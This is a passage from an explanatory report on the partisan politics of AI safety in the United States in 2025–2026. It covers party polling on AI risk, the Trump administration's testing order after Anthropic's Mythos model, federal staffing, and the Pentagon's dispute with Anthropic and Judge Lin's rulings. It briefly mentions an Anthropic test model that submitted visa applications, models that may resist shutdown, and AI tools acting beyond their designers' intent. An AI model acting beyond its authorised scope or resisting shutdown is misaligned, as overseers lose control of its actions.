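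Differences in wording also make it hard to compare polls from different years. People can agree that something could happen someday without being concerned about it. In August 2023, 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans told YouGov that AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race, according to WIOD's *Poll* (2023). But YouGov also found that year that only 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity.

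YouGov has since repeated the question about concern, which makes it the best available measure of change. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals were concerned by September 2026, compared with 44% of conservatives. Conservatives had previously been more concerned by 3 points, so the gap reversed and grew to 17 points, almost entirely because concern rose among liberals. Ideology and party are not quite the same, but they overlap enough for this to be relevant to how Republican and Democratic voters differ.

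General unease about AI followed a similar path. Republicans were clearly more worried than Democrats when Pew Research Center first asked in 2021. By June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, according to Pew's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. Clearer Thinking, a group that studies reasoning and decision-making, found in October 2025 that political alignment had no significant effect on people's overall concern about AI.

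By early 2026, Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to view AI negatively. In an NBC News survey of 1,000 registered voters from 27 February to 3 March, 56% of Democrats and 33% of Republicans had a negative view of it (results reposted in The Greek Courier, 2026).

### Support for rules

More voters support safety rules than fear extinction, and the parties differ less over the rules. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, asked whether people put safety or innovation first. 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans chose safety, while 18% of Republicans chose innovation. In May, Fox News (2026) found that 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans favoured putting the public interest first.

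These questions are easy to agree with because they mention no particular law. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a June poll that offered a choice of policies. Voters in both parties preferred mandatory safety and security standards to either no regulation or a ban, and overriding state AI laws was the least popular proposal. The institute campaigns for regulation, so it had an incentive to word the questions in ways that would increase support for it.

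Quinnipiac University, which has no such interest, got an even more lopsided result in September. Its poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that 86% of adults favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% were against. Even if every opponent were a Republican, they would make up only about a third of Republicans.

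The parties do divide over how much to give up for safety. In the Politico poll, 48% said AI was "good enough" and developers should pause, while 31% wanted them to continue. Among Harris voters, 58% supported a pause, compared with 44% of Trump voters. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that respondents were split on whether to slow down if America might fall behind, and that Trump voters especially wanted to stay ahead of China and other countries. Nine months earlier, *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported for Fox News that 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach to rapid progress that would keep America ahead of China. A careful approach sounds as if it has no drawbacks, so it may appeal even to voters who would object to falling behind.

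AP-NORC, the Associated Press's polling centre at the University of Chicago, found the same division when it interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. Similar shares of both parties said that keeping AI under human control and protecting workers should be high priorities for the government. Republicans cared more about economic growth and competing with China, while Democrats cared more about the environment.

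Voters in the two parties also disagree about working with other governments. In the May Fox News poll, 6 in 10 Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, and 6 in 10 Republicans wanted it to act alone. Safety advocates therefore start with the support of most Republican voters if they want compulsory testing, but not if they want an international slowdown.

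Some of this disagreement is older than the accusation against the movement. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) compares surveys of local policymakers from 2022 and 2023. Republican officials were consistently less willing than Democratic officials to regulate AI, but by 2023 a majority of Republicans also supported regulation.

### Trust in parties and in Trump

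Few voters who want caution on AI trust Democrats to deliver it, which suggests that they don't see AI safety as a Democratic cause. AP-NORC found that 64% of adults thought AI was moving too fast, but only 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle it, while 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that only about half of each party's own supporters preferred their party on AI.

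Other pollsters have found small leads for one party or the other. In an April poll of 1,001 registered voters by Fox News (2026), voters preferred Democrats by 51% to 46%, a lead within the margin of error. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that a September New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small edge. In the Fox poll, 97% of voters picked a party, while AP-NORC let people answer "neither", which was the most popular answer.

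The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,330 citizens in February and March whether Harris would have done better or worse than Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 24% said she would have done about the same, a larger share than in any other area. The researchers suggest that AI was still too new to have established party lines.

Questions about Trump himself are more divisive. In *Trump and AI*, 4% of Democrats approved of how he was handling AI policy, compared with 40% of Republicans. But 77% of the Republicans surveyed approved of his performance as president. Those who didn't approve of his AI policy were mostly unsure about it (42% of all Republicans) rather than opposed to it (18%). A president has the best chance of persuading people who like him but have no opinion on the policy in question.

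### How voters take cues from leaders

Most people have no time to study AI policy, so many adopt the judgement of a politician they trust, which political scientists call taking a cue. Trump's "hoax" posts of 14 September were a clear cue. Supporters with no firm view may adopt his, particularly if no other Republican contradicts him, while opponents may worry more because of the same posts. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), John Zaller argued that people who follow politics closely tend to divide along party lines first, because they know what their leaders think.

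Experiments on other issues show that cues from parties and their leaders can strongly influence people's views. The psychologist Geoffrey Cohen (2003) asked students to judge welfare plans and told them which party supported each one. Liberals backed a harsh plan, and conservatives backed a generous one, when they believed their own party supported it. Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope (2019) told some Republicans that Trump held a conservative position on an issue and others that he held a liberal one. On average, the Republicans moved toward whichever position they heard.

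Such cues seem likely to sway opinion on AI because few people care enough about it to have settled views. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June, about 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% ranked it among their top two issues (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

Voters could split by party over AI risk, as they did over climate change. In 1997 roughly half of each party told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three quarters of Democrats and four in ten Republicans said so. As with AI, most of the change was among people on the left.

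If the accusation is making AI risk partisan, polls that repeat the same question should show Republicans becoming less worried after officials made the accusation, while independents' views hold steady. Worry should fall most among Republicans who follow the news, and Republican support for particular rules, such as compulsory testing, should fall too. A wider gap between the parties is not enough evidence, because the gap can also widen if Democrats become more worried.

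### Did Trump's posts change anything?

The table lists polls on worry about AI in date order. The Politico figures are for Harris and Trump voters, and the others are for Democrats and Republicans.

| Date | Pollster | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | YouGov | AI could someday threaten humanity's existence | 75% | 78% | −3 |
| June 2025 | Pew | More concerned than excited | 51% | 50% | 1 |
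| February–March 2026 | NBC News | Negative view of AI | 56% | 33% | 23 |
| July 2026 | University of Wisconsin | AI is at least somewhat risky for society | 85% | 84% | 1 |
| 13–15 September 2026 | Politico | At least a moderate risk of destroying humanity | 70% | 60% | 10 |
| 18–21 September 2026 | YouGov | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| 24–28 September 2026 | AP-NORC | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 |

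The last four rows are weak evidence that Trump split the parties within a fortnight. The July figures, from University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), are nearly identical for the two parties, while two polls after his posts have gaps of more than 20 points. But the Wisconsin survey counted everyone who thought AI at least "somewhat" risky, which was about 85% of people and left little room for the parties to differ. YouGov counted only those who chose "very serious". NBC News had also found a gap of 23 points six months before the posts.

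YouGov's figures for liberals and conservatives are better evidence because the question stayed the same. They were online by 15 September, the day after Trump's main posts, so most of the gap between the two groups had probably opened before he posted. Conservatives were about as worried as in 2023, which suggests that attacks on "doomers" had not been changing their minds. A critic of Trump could answer that three years of alarming news should have made conservatives more worried too, and that their leaders may have kept them calm, which the figures can't rule out.

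Another possible explanation, which *Support for AI Development* (2024) suggests, is that people are more comfortable with a powerful new technology when their own party is in charge. Its daily tracking shows that Republicans have supported AI development more than Democrats have since December 2024, the month after the Republican Party won the presidency and both houses of Congress. If this explanation is right, the gap may be due more to Trump being president than to anything his officials say about effective altruism, and it could shrink or reverse under a Democrat.

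Forlini wrote in September that anti-AI feeling seemed to have grown since the administration began its campaign, and cited the Politico poll. A single poll cannot show growth, and Public First finished this one the day after Trump's posts, before most people could have heard much about effective altruism. The campaign could still backfire, or slowly work.

Researchers could learn more from an experiment than from another month of polling. They would describe the same testing rule to all participants and attribute it at random to Josh Hawley, Joe Biden or nobody. The difference in Republican support between the Biden version and the unattributed one would show how much a Democratic label lowers that support.

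*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) comes fairly close to measuring how much a party label reduces support for an AI safety proposal. To see whether people excuse their own side, the study told some participants about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic candidates and others about deceptive uses by Republican ones. But this links a party to misconduct rather than to a safety proposal, so it can't be used to estimate the label's effect. The study also asked about AI regulation. In a group of 1,477 people who rated the Republican Party far above the Democratic Party, about 41% wanted an immediate halt to developing and using powerful AI systems.

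### What voters' views say about the charge

These polls are fairly strong evidence against the claim that AI safety policies serve only Democratic ends, since most Republicans want the government to keep AI under control and put safety ahead of innovation. If the Politico poll is right, about 46 million of the roughly 77 million people who voted for Trump in 2024 see at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and very few of them can have any connection with effective altruism.

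But voters' opinions are not evidence of who pays for the movement, how its staff vote or whether Democrats direct it. An organisation run entirely by Democrats could ask for a law that most Republicans like. David Sacks could accept all the polling and still say, as Roytburg reports he did, that rich donors manufactured the public's distrust.

Voters who worry about AI don't necessarily share the AI safety movement's reasons. Quinnipiac found that 52% of adults were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents doing harm on their own. One Minnesota truck driver told Ortutay and Sanders that his main fear was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and then brought up the film *The Terminator*. He would probably support some of the rules the movement wants but might not share its priorities.

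Politicians also have to consider how much voters care. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026), most voters said that Trump's administration and Congress take AI's risks too lightly and that they want new regulations. But only 6% ranked AI among their top two issues in early summer, so a Republican in Congress could side with Trump against a popular safety bill and expect to lose few votes over it.

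## How much influence have AI safety advocates lost under Trump?

AI safety advocates lost most of their influence over the White House in the first half of 2025, before Trump's officials began accusing them of partisanship that October. The advocates lost the main federal requirement on frontier developers and many contacts in government, but the government's testing centre survived. In spring 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials so much that they adopted a weak version of the testing advocates had asked for.

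### The first year

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's AI order along with 77 other Biden orders and memoranda. Developers no longer had to tell the government what they were training or what their safety tests had found. Three days later Trump signed a replacement order, reproduced in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, that describes existing AI policies as "barriers to American AI innovation" and makes "global AI dominance" the aim of federal policy. The order gave three advisers, including David Sacks, 180 days to write an action plan.

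JD Vance took the same message to an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, and that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety". He also said that when "a massive incumbent" wants safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would help the public or the incumbent. Sacks made much the same argument about Anthropic eight months later.

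The American delegation included no one from the AI Safety Institute (AISI), and the United States refused to sign the summit's declaration. Britain also refused, and the same week its Labour government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. A centre-left government was dropping the word "safety" at the same time as Trump's, which suggests the word was losing favour for reasons beyond American party politics.

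The AISI lost its director, Elizabeth Kelly, that month. News outlets reported that its parent agency, NIST, was preparing to dismiss about 500 probationary employees, recent hires with little job protection. The institute was only a year old, so it had many of them. But the administration was dismissing such employees across the government, so the threat to the institute's staff is poor evidence of hostility to AI safety. Better evidence came in March, when NIST sent the institute's outside research partners a new agreement. NIST had dropped "AI safety" from the skills it expected of them and now asked them to help reduce "ideological bias" in models.

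When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". But CAISI kept the voluntary agreements with developers and still tested models for cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also began assessing Chinese models, and its budget stayed about the same as under Biden.

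Trump's AI action plan followed on 23 July. It contains more than 90 recommendations, and its main drafter was Dean Ball, then a White House adviser, according to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*. Sacks's podcast, *All-In*, co-hosted the launch. Goldman's *Silicon Valley’s elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump’s AI Action Plan* (2025) called the launch a "surreal fusion of podcast and policy". Trump signed three orders to go with the plan, on "woke AI" in government, faster permits for data centres, and AI exports, according to Arnold & Porter's *America’s AI Action Plan* (2025).

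The plan nevertheless included several things that safety researchers wanted. It proposed tests for weapons risks, screening of DNA orders, and research on interpretability (working out why a model gives the answers it does) and on keeping AI systems under control. It also stated that developers often cannot explain what their models do. Safety advocates could still get their ideas into federal policy in July 2025, provided the ideas imposed no duty on AI companies.

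That left the states as the only source of binding rules, and Trump's order of December 2025 set the Justice Department against them. The department has since joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The law covers bias in decisions such as hiring, so the case is a bigger threat to civil rights groups than to the AI safety movement. But two months after the order, the White House privately pressured Doug Fiefia in Utah over a bill on catastrophic risk.

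### What did officials do about Mythos?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to the government and a small group of other organisations. Anthropic's relations with the administration were already bad, because in February Trump had ordered agencies to stop using its products. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried about what such a model could do to the financial system. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, took his concerns seriously and helped to reopen contact with the company, Axios reported. The model's hacking ability persuaded them after years of lobbying by the AI safety movement had failed to.

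Officials then spent weeks negotiating an executive order on testing. Under the draft, companies could choose to give security agencies access to their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. The Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies both wanted to run the testing, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026). Kevin Hassett, who heads the National Economic Council, suggested a stronger system, modelled on the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines. Wiles rebuked him on social media, saying the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

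Anthropic and OpenAI supported the voluntary plan. More than 60 Trump loyalists, including Steve Bannon, wanted more, and signed a letter organised by the conservative group Humans First that urged Trump to have powerful models tested and approved before release.

Trump was to sign the order on 21 May, and executives were already travelling to Washington for the ceremony when he postponed it. Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, had attended briefings on the order that week and reportedly said he would not oppose it. He then told Trump that voluntary tests would work like a licence in practice, and that a later administration could easily make them compulsory. Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also spoke to Trump, though Musk said his call came after the decision and that he hadn't known what was in the order. Semafor reported that the order's opponents succeeded by appealing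 to sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and on Vance's staff.

Trump said he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. A source quoted in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) gave other reasons, saying that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the executive order was "just something doomers wanted".

Twelve days later Trump signed a revised version, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It works in three steps:

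- Security agencies develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks.
- The director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
- Developers may give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners, and may work with it to choose the partners.

Under the order's terms, nothing in this section authorises compulsory licensing. In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the lobbying firm BGR compared the two versions and found two notable differences in this part: the maximum period of access fell from 90 days to 30, and officials now had to consult the commerce secretary. Some industry officials had wanted only 14 days.

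Safety advocates could count the order as a partial success. The law firm Taft notes in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* that none of Trump's earlier orders had given the government a role in assessing advanced models. But the testing covers only cyberattacks, so a company could complete the procedure without anyone checking whether its model helps people make a biological virus or resists being shut down.

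A little-known site reported on 9 June that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model evaluations, of which there were already more than 40 (The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026)). A writer for Tech Policy Press objected that the new approach strengthened intelligence agencies and a few powerful companies while "leaving everyone else in the dark". That month Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote a letter praising CAISI's research and arguing that more of it would help American developers (Budd (2026), in *CAISI Letter*). The agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework, and in September a coalition was still asking the White House to release it, according to ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*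 (2026).

Officials could still control individual models despite the ban on compulsory licensing. The White House had already stopped Anthropic from giving Mythos to more companies. About a week after Trump signed the order, Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic, which led the company to take down Mythos and another model, Fable. Axios described the result as effectively a licensing regime that could extend to other labs.

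### Who runs AI policy now?

Sacks stepped down as AI czar on 26 March 2026, and no one formally replaced him for six months. Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council, who had worked with him and Sriram Krishnan on overriding state AI laws, carried on their agenda inside the White House, according to Axios. In May, Sacks could still help stop an order with a telephone call, a disappointment for anyone who had hoped his departure would help the AI safety movement.

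CAISI had three leaders in the same period. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had done safety research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and then dropped him. In *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), a department official says only that the department decided to go in another direction. The Washington Post reported, according to MeriTalk, that the White House had Burns removed after realising he had worked for Anthropic. Axios reported that his replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head.

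Jay Clayton, who became czar on 4 October, is a lawyer and former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, so he has more experience of regulating an industry than Sacks had. According to Duster, the work of Clayton's Super Intelligence Force includes dealing with consumers, religious organisations and "Public Interest Groups". Safety groups could use that as a formal channel to officials, if those officials choose to hear them.

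Clayton shares the leadership with Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who called the ideology behind AI safety dystopian; Scott Kupor, a former managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz; and Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025. Sacks also keeps a role as co-chair of the president's council of science advisers. Clayton has Sacks's title and most of his coordinating duties, but investors and opponents of the AI safety movement still have a large say.

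### From "hoax" to incident reports

The administration's actions in autumn 2026 were milder than its language. In September Trump called the threat of AI destroying humanity a hoax, but that month his administration also announced a dialogue with China about AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents. The two positions are compatible if officials fear hackers and accidents but not a machine takeover. Still, it is odd to open talks with a rival power about AI while maintaining that the president is the only guardrail it needs.

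Clayton's task force held its first official meeting on 15 October. It asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The June order did not cover control of models, which is the AI safety movement's central concern. However, the task force did not discuss new laws or rules. If the advisers are the council that Sacks co-chairs, one of the movement's main critics will also help write the report.

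The leaders also complained to AI companies that week in October about "delayed notification" of the government and "inadequate corrective action". The first case they cited was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. In September, officials had accused companies of frightening the public with warnings. Michael is now building a system through which laboratories would report hacks, breaches and jailbreaks (tricks that get around a model's safeguards). Advocates have wanted incident reporting for years, but they wanted the law to require it and the public to learn more of the results. The new system relies on the pledge that Trump persuaded chief executives to sign, which he calls "morally binding".

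The task force has 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. By then it will have to deal with a Democratic Congress.

### What will a Democratic Congress change?

Democrats won both houses on 3 November, taking at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). From January they will chair every committee, which lets them choose hearing topics and compel witnesses to appear (Bracy, 2026, *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*). Safety advocates will no longer need Ted Cruz's agreement to get a bill through the Senate Commerce Committee, or Speaker Mike Johnson's to get a vote in the House.

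Several Democrats have plans that resemble the movement's. Lori Trahan wants independent experts to test leading models and companies to be liable for harm, her deputy chief of staff told Reuters in a story carried by Claims Journal as *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). Greg Casar, who leads the House progressives, wants AI executives to testify under oath. In October, Democratic committee leaders asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to report cases in which their AI tools did things the designers had not intended. They could not compel answers while in the minority, but they can issue subpoenas from January.

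Democrats have other priorities too. Chuck Schumer, who expects to become majority leader, promised to protect consumers from the energy costs of data centres, which doesn't address the risk of misaligned models. Zoe Lofgren, who wants to chair the House Science Committee, will listen to safety advocates but may not back their bills. She opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 and questioned NIST's partnership with RAND.

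Industry lobbyists are also turning to the winners. In *Democrats Have A Mandate. They Can’t Repeat Congress’s Tech Governance Failures*, Haven (2026) expects technology companies to use their money and access to win Democrats back, and argues that both parties have given in to such pressure before. Haven runs Data & Society, a research institute that wants stricter rules for the industry.

Trump can veto any bill Congress passes, and an override takes two thirds of both houses, so compulsory rules still need many Republican votes or the president's consent. Democrats could attach AI provisions to spending bills that he can't easily veto. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, told Reuters that legislation is much more likely than people expect because an AI crisis might overcome Trump's opposition. Shakeel Hashim of Transformer predicted that a bill on frontier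 models would pass in early 2027 and that Trump might even sign it, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026).

The movement's new access carries a risk. If its bills now come mainly from Democratic chairs and Trump vetoes them, AI safety will look more like a Democratic project than it did in 2025, even if the bills are the same.

### What caused the losses?

Sacks's attacks of October 2025 came too late to explain the earlier losses. But Republicans had already associated AI safety with the left when they attacked Biden's executive order on AI in their 2024 platform and when Cruz inquired into RAND's part in it. Trump revoked the order along with other Biden documents, most of which had nothing to do with AI, so Biden's signature may have been reason enough to revoke it. Partisanship therefore helps to explain why Trump revoked the whole order.

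The Trump administration kept the AI Safety Institute and the testing of AI models for weapons risks, but got rid of the duties on companies. This fits a general aim of deregulation. If officials had rejected AI safety as a Democratic cause, they would probably have closed the institute and dropped the testing too. Trump was deregulating across industries, and in January 2025 he ordered agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal whenever they proposed a new one.

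The treatment of conservatives who sought AI regulation also supports this explanation. Bannon and his co-signers asked for compulsory approval of models the same week Trump shelved a voluntary scheme, and Fiefia's bill failed even though he is a Republican. If AI safety's association with Democrats had been the main obstacle, requests from Trump's supporters should have done noticeably better.

Deregulation can't explain the controls on Mythos, though. An administration that only wanted to leave companies alone would not have decided who could use one company's model. Officials seem to object most to rules that would apply to every company in advance and limit officials' own freedom to decide. They were willing to restrain one company when its model worried them.

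Competition with China is the reason Trump gives most often, and he probably means it. Basu lists the race with China first among the things that attract Trump to AI, ahead of a booming stock market and visible construction. But the rivalry can also justify safety measures, such as testing how much models could help foreign hackers or keeping the best chips at home. If beating China had been his overriding aim, Trump probably wouldn't have let Nvidia sell the H200 to Chinese buyers while treating a 90-day testing period as a threat to America's lead. The China argument seems to have prevailed mostly when it matched the industry's interests.

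Investors' influence is easiest to see in May 2026, because the draft order can be compared with the signed one. Their intervention delayed the order by twelve days and cut the maximum testing period by two thirds, a real concession by advocates, but the policy survived. The industry was also divided, since Semafor and Kahn both found that OpenAI supported the order. Investors probably had more effect through appointments. Sacks and Krishnan were already in the White House when it wrote the action plan and the order against state laws, and nobody had to lobby them. But Trump chose those advisers, presumably in part because he already agreed with them, so their influence is hard to separate from his own dislike of regulation.

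The partisan label has mattered more for people than for policies. A source contemptuously dismissed the May order as something "doomers wanted", but Trump signed most of the same policy within a fortnight. Burns got no second chance. If the Post's account is right, his past work for Anthropic disqualified him from running an office whose work the administration wanted to continue. Even that case is ambiguous, because the White House was in a dispute with Anthropic over military contracts and might have rejected any former employee, including a Republican. Clearer evidence would be officials turning away qualified safety researchers who had never worked for Anthropic, but no such case has come to light.

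## Was Anthropic penalised for its politics?

In February 2026 the Trump administration ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. A federal judge ruled in August that officials had illegally punished the company for publicly criticising the government. She did not rule that they had punished it for supporting Democrats, and in September an appeals court ruled for the government in a narrower case. Anthropic is the best test of whether the accusation against AI safety has had consequences. Curi and Caputo report that people around Trump regard Dario Amodei as the chief spokesman for AI safety. The officials who cut off his company described it in the same terms they use for the movement.

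### Amodei's record with Trump

Amodei had given Trump's officials several reasons to see him as an opponent. Before the 2024 election he urged people he knew to vote for Kamala Harris and called Trump a "feudal warlord". In January 2025 he went to the World Economic Forum in Davos instead of the inauguration, which the heads of several rival companies attended. He later stopped using two law firms, Skadden Arps and Latham & Watkins, because they had made deals with Trump to avoid punishment. Anthropic also lobbied against the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, and Amodei called the ban "far too blunt an instrument" in The New York Times.

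According to The Wall Street Journal, David Sacks saw the Davos trip, Anthropic's Biden-era hires and its links with Open Philanthropy as signs that the company would not support Trump's agenda. Officials close to Sacks looked into whether Anthropic's model, Claude, was "woke AI".

Yet the government kept buying more from Anthropic. Semafor reported in May 2025 that Trump officials were complaining about the hires. In June the government gave Claude its highest security certification for unclassified data. In July the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million, and in August the government's purchasing agency arranged for all three branches to use Claude. The officials who complained probably didn't sign these contracts, but Anthropic's politics alone were evidently not enough to get it banned in 2025.

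### The two uses Anthropic refused

The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, had used Claude since November 2024, at first through the defence contractor Palantir. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms were looser for the military than for the public, and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and kill people without a human decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude and had no technical means of stopping Claude from answering.

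In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department-wide AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that lawmakers had not written existing surveillance law with AI in mind. For example, an agency might lawfully hold millions of records that it never had enough analysts to read, and a model could read them all. The Pentagon answered that Congress and the courts decide what is lawful, and a supplier should not add further rules.

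On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his staff to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract, so the demand was not aimed only at Anthropic. When he met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. Otherwise he would declare it a "supply chain risk", or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on the 26th, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

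Trump responded the next afternoon, before the deadline. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" run by "Leftwing nut jobs" and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later Hegseth accused the company of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'". He ordered the Pentagon to designate it a supply chain risk and said no military contractor could do any business with it.

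### What does the label mean for contractors?

Congress wrote the 2011 supply chain law to deal with sabotage. It defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a national security system, for instance by hiding malicious code in a component. In a March opinion, reposted on a discussion site as *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, Lin wrote that the government had never before applied that label to an American company.

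The formal designation of 3 March was much narrower than Hegseth's post. A contractor could no longer build Claude into a system for directing troops, but it could still use Claude to answer its customers' questions. The government's lawyer agreed that a contractor's programmers could use Anthropic's coding tool to write software for a national security system. The lawyer also told Lin that Hegseth's ban on all other business with Anthropic had "absolutely no legal effect at all", and answered "I don't know" when she asked why Hegseth had announced it.

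The Pentagon issued a second designation the same day under a 2018 law, which is why two courts became involved.

| Measure | What it prohibited | Result in court so far |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's post, 27 February | Use of Anthropic's products by any federal agency | Lin ruled it illegal retaliation |
| Hegseth's post, 27 February | Any business between military contractors and Anthropic | Lin ruled it illegal retaliation, and the government conceded that no law authorised it |
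| Designation under the 2011 law | Supplying national security systems, directly or as a subcontractor | Lin ruled it illegal |
| Designation under the 2018 law | Claude in the Pentagon's supply chain | The appeals court upheld it |

In early March, companies did not know how little of Hegseth's post was enforceable. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic to ask what the measures meant for them. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a Food and Drug Administration contract unrelated to weapons. Anthropic told the court that the full measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Anthropic was trying to prove harm when it gave that estimate, and Lin issued the injunction before anyone could check it.

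1789 Capital, a venture capital firm associated with Donald Trump Jr., also abandoned an investment in Anthropic worth hundreds of millions of dollars because of the dispute. This was a private firm's decision, not a government penalty. But a firm so close to the president's family had an obvious reason to avoid a company he was attacking, and other investors may have avoided Anthropic for the same reason.

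### Why did Lin rule for Anthropic?

The First Amendment bars officials from punishing people for what they say. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that the law protected its speech, that the penalty would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the penalty. The government could still win by proving that it would have imposed the same penalty even if Anthropic had kept quiet.

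The government did not dispute that the measures would discourage people from speaking, but argued that Anthropic's position in a contract negotiation was not speech. Lin answered that the company had publicly debated how the military should use AI, which is a matter of public concern.

Lin relied on the officials' own words to assess their motive. Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Amodei for the Pentagon, also wrote the four-page memo that justified the designation. He wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic had been "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Michael dated the memo 2 March, three days after Hegseth had announced the decision. Lin concluded that officials had probably decided first and found reasons later.

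On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction, which suspended the measures while the case continued. She called them "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". The injunction left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier, because Anthropic had never claimed a right to the military's business.

The government's case had weakened by the time of Lin's final ruling on 27 August. In March Michael had told her that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government did not contest this. Its lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. Lin replied that the Pentagon tests each version before using it, and that many other suppliers could tamper with their products too. She wrote that Anthropic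 differed from them only in having asked questions and explained its refusal in public.

She also found that the government had violated the company's right to due process by giving it no chance to respond beforehand, and that Hegseth had skipped steps the 2011 law requires. For example, he had to explain to Congress which milder measures he had considered, but his letters did not mention any.

### Criticism or party ties?

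Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. She wrote in a footnote that she was not deciding the company's other claim, that officials had discriminated against its viewpoint, which would have brought her closer to the question of politics. She quoted Trump's "Radical Left" and "nut jobs" as evidence that officials objected to Anthropic's rhetoric and ideology, but she did not find that they had punished it for helping Democrats or that they would have treated a Republican critic better.

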